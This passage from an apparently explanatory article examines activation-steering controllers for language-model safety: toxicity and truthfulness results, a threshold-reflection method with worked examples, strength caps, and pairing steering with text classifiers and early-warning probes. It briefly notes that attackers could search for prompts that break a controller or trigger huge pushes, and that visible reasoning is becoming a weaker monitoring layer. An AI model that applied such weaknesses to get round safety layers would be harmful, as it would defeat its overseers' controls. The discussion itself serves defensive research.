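The results were strong, but other measures sometimes got worse. Toxic continuations fell from 5.1% to 0.1% for Llama 3 8B with no loss on MMLU. For Gemma 2 2B they fell from 4.2% to 0.2%, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 9.0 to 12.3. On a test of truthfulness, Qwen2.5 32B's combined score for true and informative answers rose from 55% to 85%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. A simpler controller using the same live signal scored 79% on both tests.

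This feedback still comes from the activations, so a controller could hit its target without producing the desired behaviour. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a more direct approach for robots. At each step, the controller compares a measured result, such as height, with a target and adjusts the edit. In a chat service, a text classifier could score each sentence, and the software could use that score to adjust the edit's strength for the next one. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Skifstad and colleagues do this.

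Attackers can also look for prompts on which the controller's predictions fail. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in a related method for video models. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) also lists stability over long outputs as an open problem for feedback controllers.

Every such system needs an upper limit on its strength. One of Herbster and colleagues' conditional methods shows why. It finds an activation's position ρ along a direction v of length one and compares it with a threshold m. If ρ is below m, it changes the activation to

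h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, this reflects the activation to the other side of the threshold. For v = (1, 0) and m = 5, h = (3, 4) moves to (7, 4), a push of 4, while h = (−5, 4) moves to (15, 4), a push of 20. The method did well in their tests, preserving general abilities better than fixed steering, but an attacker might be able to find prompts that trigger very large pushes. Limiting the size of each push would prevent this. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the strength to where the input lies within the normal range of activations, so that the text stays coherent.

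The threshold also needs checking on harmless traffic. Herbster and colleagues' other conditional method moves every activation below the threshold to a fixed target. When they used it to make Llama more honest, general performance fell because many activations from neutral prompts lay near or below the threshold.

### When steering falls short

With a limit on strength, some answers will still go wrong. In the feedback example, a maximum push of 3 would leave the position at 4.8 instead of 5. The software should then stop the answer or pass it to another safety layer, because pushing harder would risk incoherent text and might still fail.

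At least one of the remaining layers, such as a text classifier or limits on tools, should not depend on activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes, which supports combining the two, although they did not test a steered model. In the invented example, a classifier that caught 80% of the last 13 harmful answers would let through two or three. But steering can change the text's style or format, so the joint test should include the classifier too.

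The UK's AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable layer.

Software may be able to detect that steering is too weak before the answer is complete. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at up to the sixth token of the answer. It compares the steered activations with the model's unsteered activations for the same text, which takes one extra pass through the model. For incoherent outcomes, it was right 87–93% of the time. It identified 68–77% of the cases in which steering was too weak, but it also classed 20–37% of successful answers as too weak.

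Fan and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and early activations may not predict a restart hundreds of tokens later. The software should therefore keep checking until the answer ends. Given the number of false alarms, it is better to respond to an early warning by sending the answer to a text classifier than by refusing the request.
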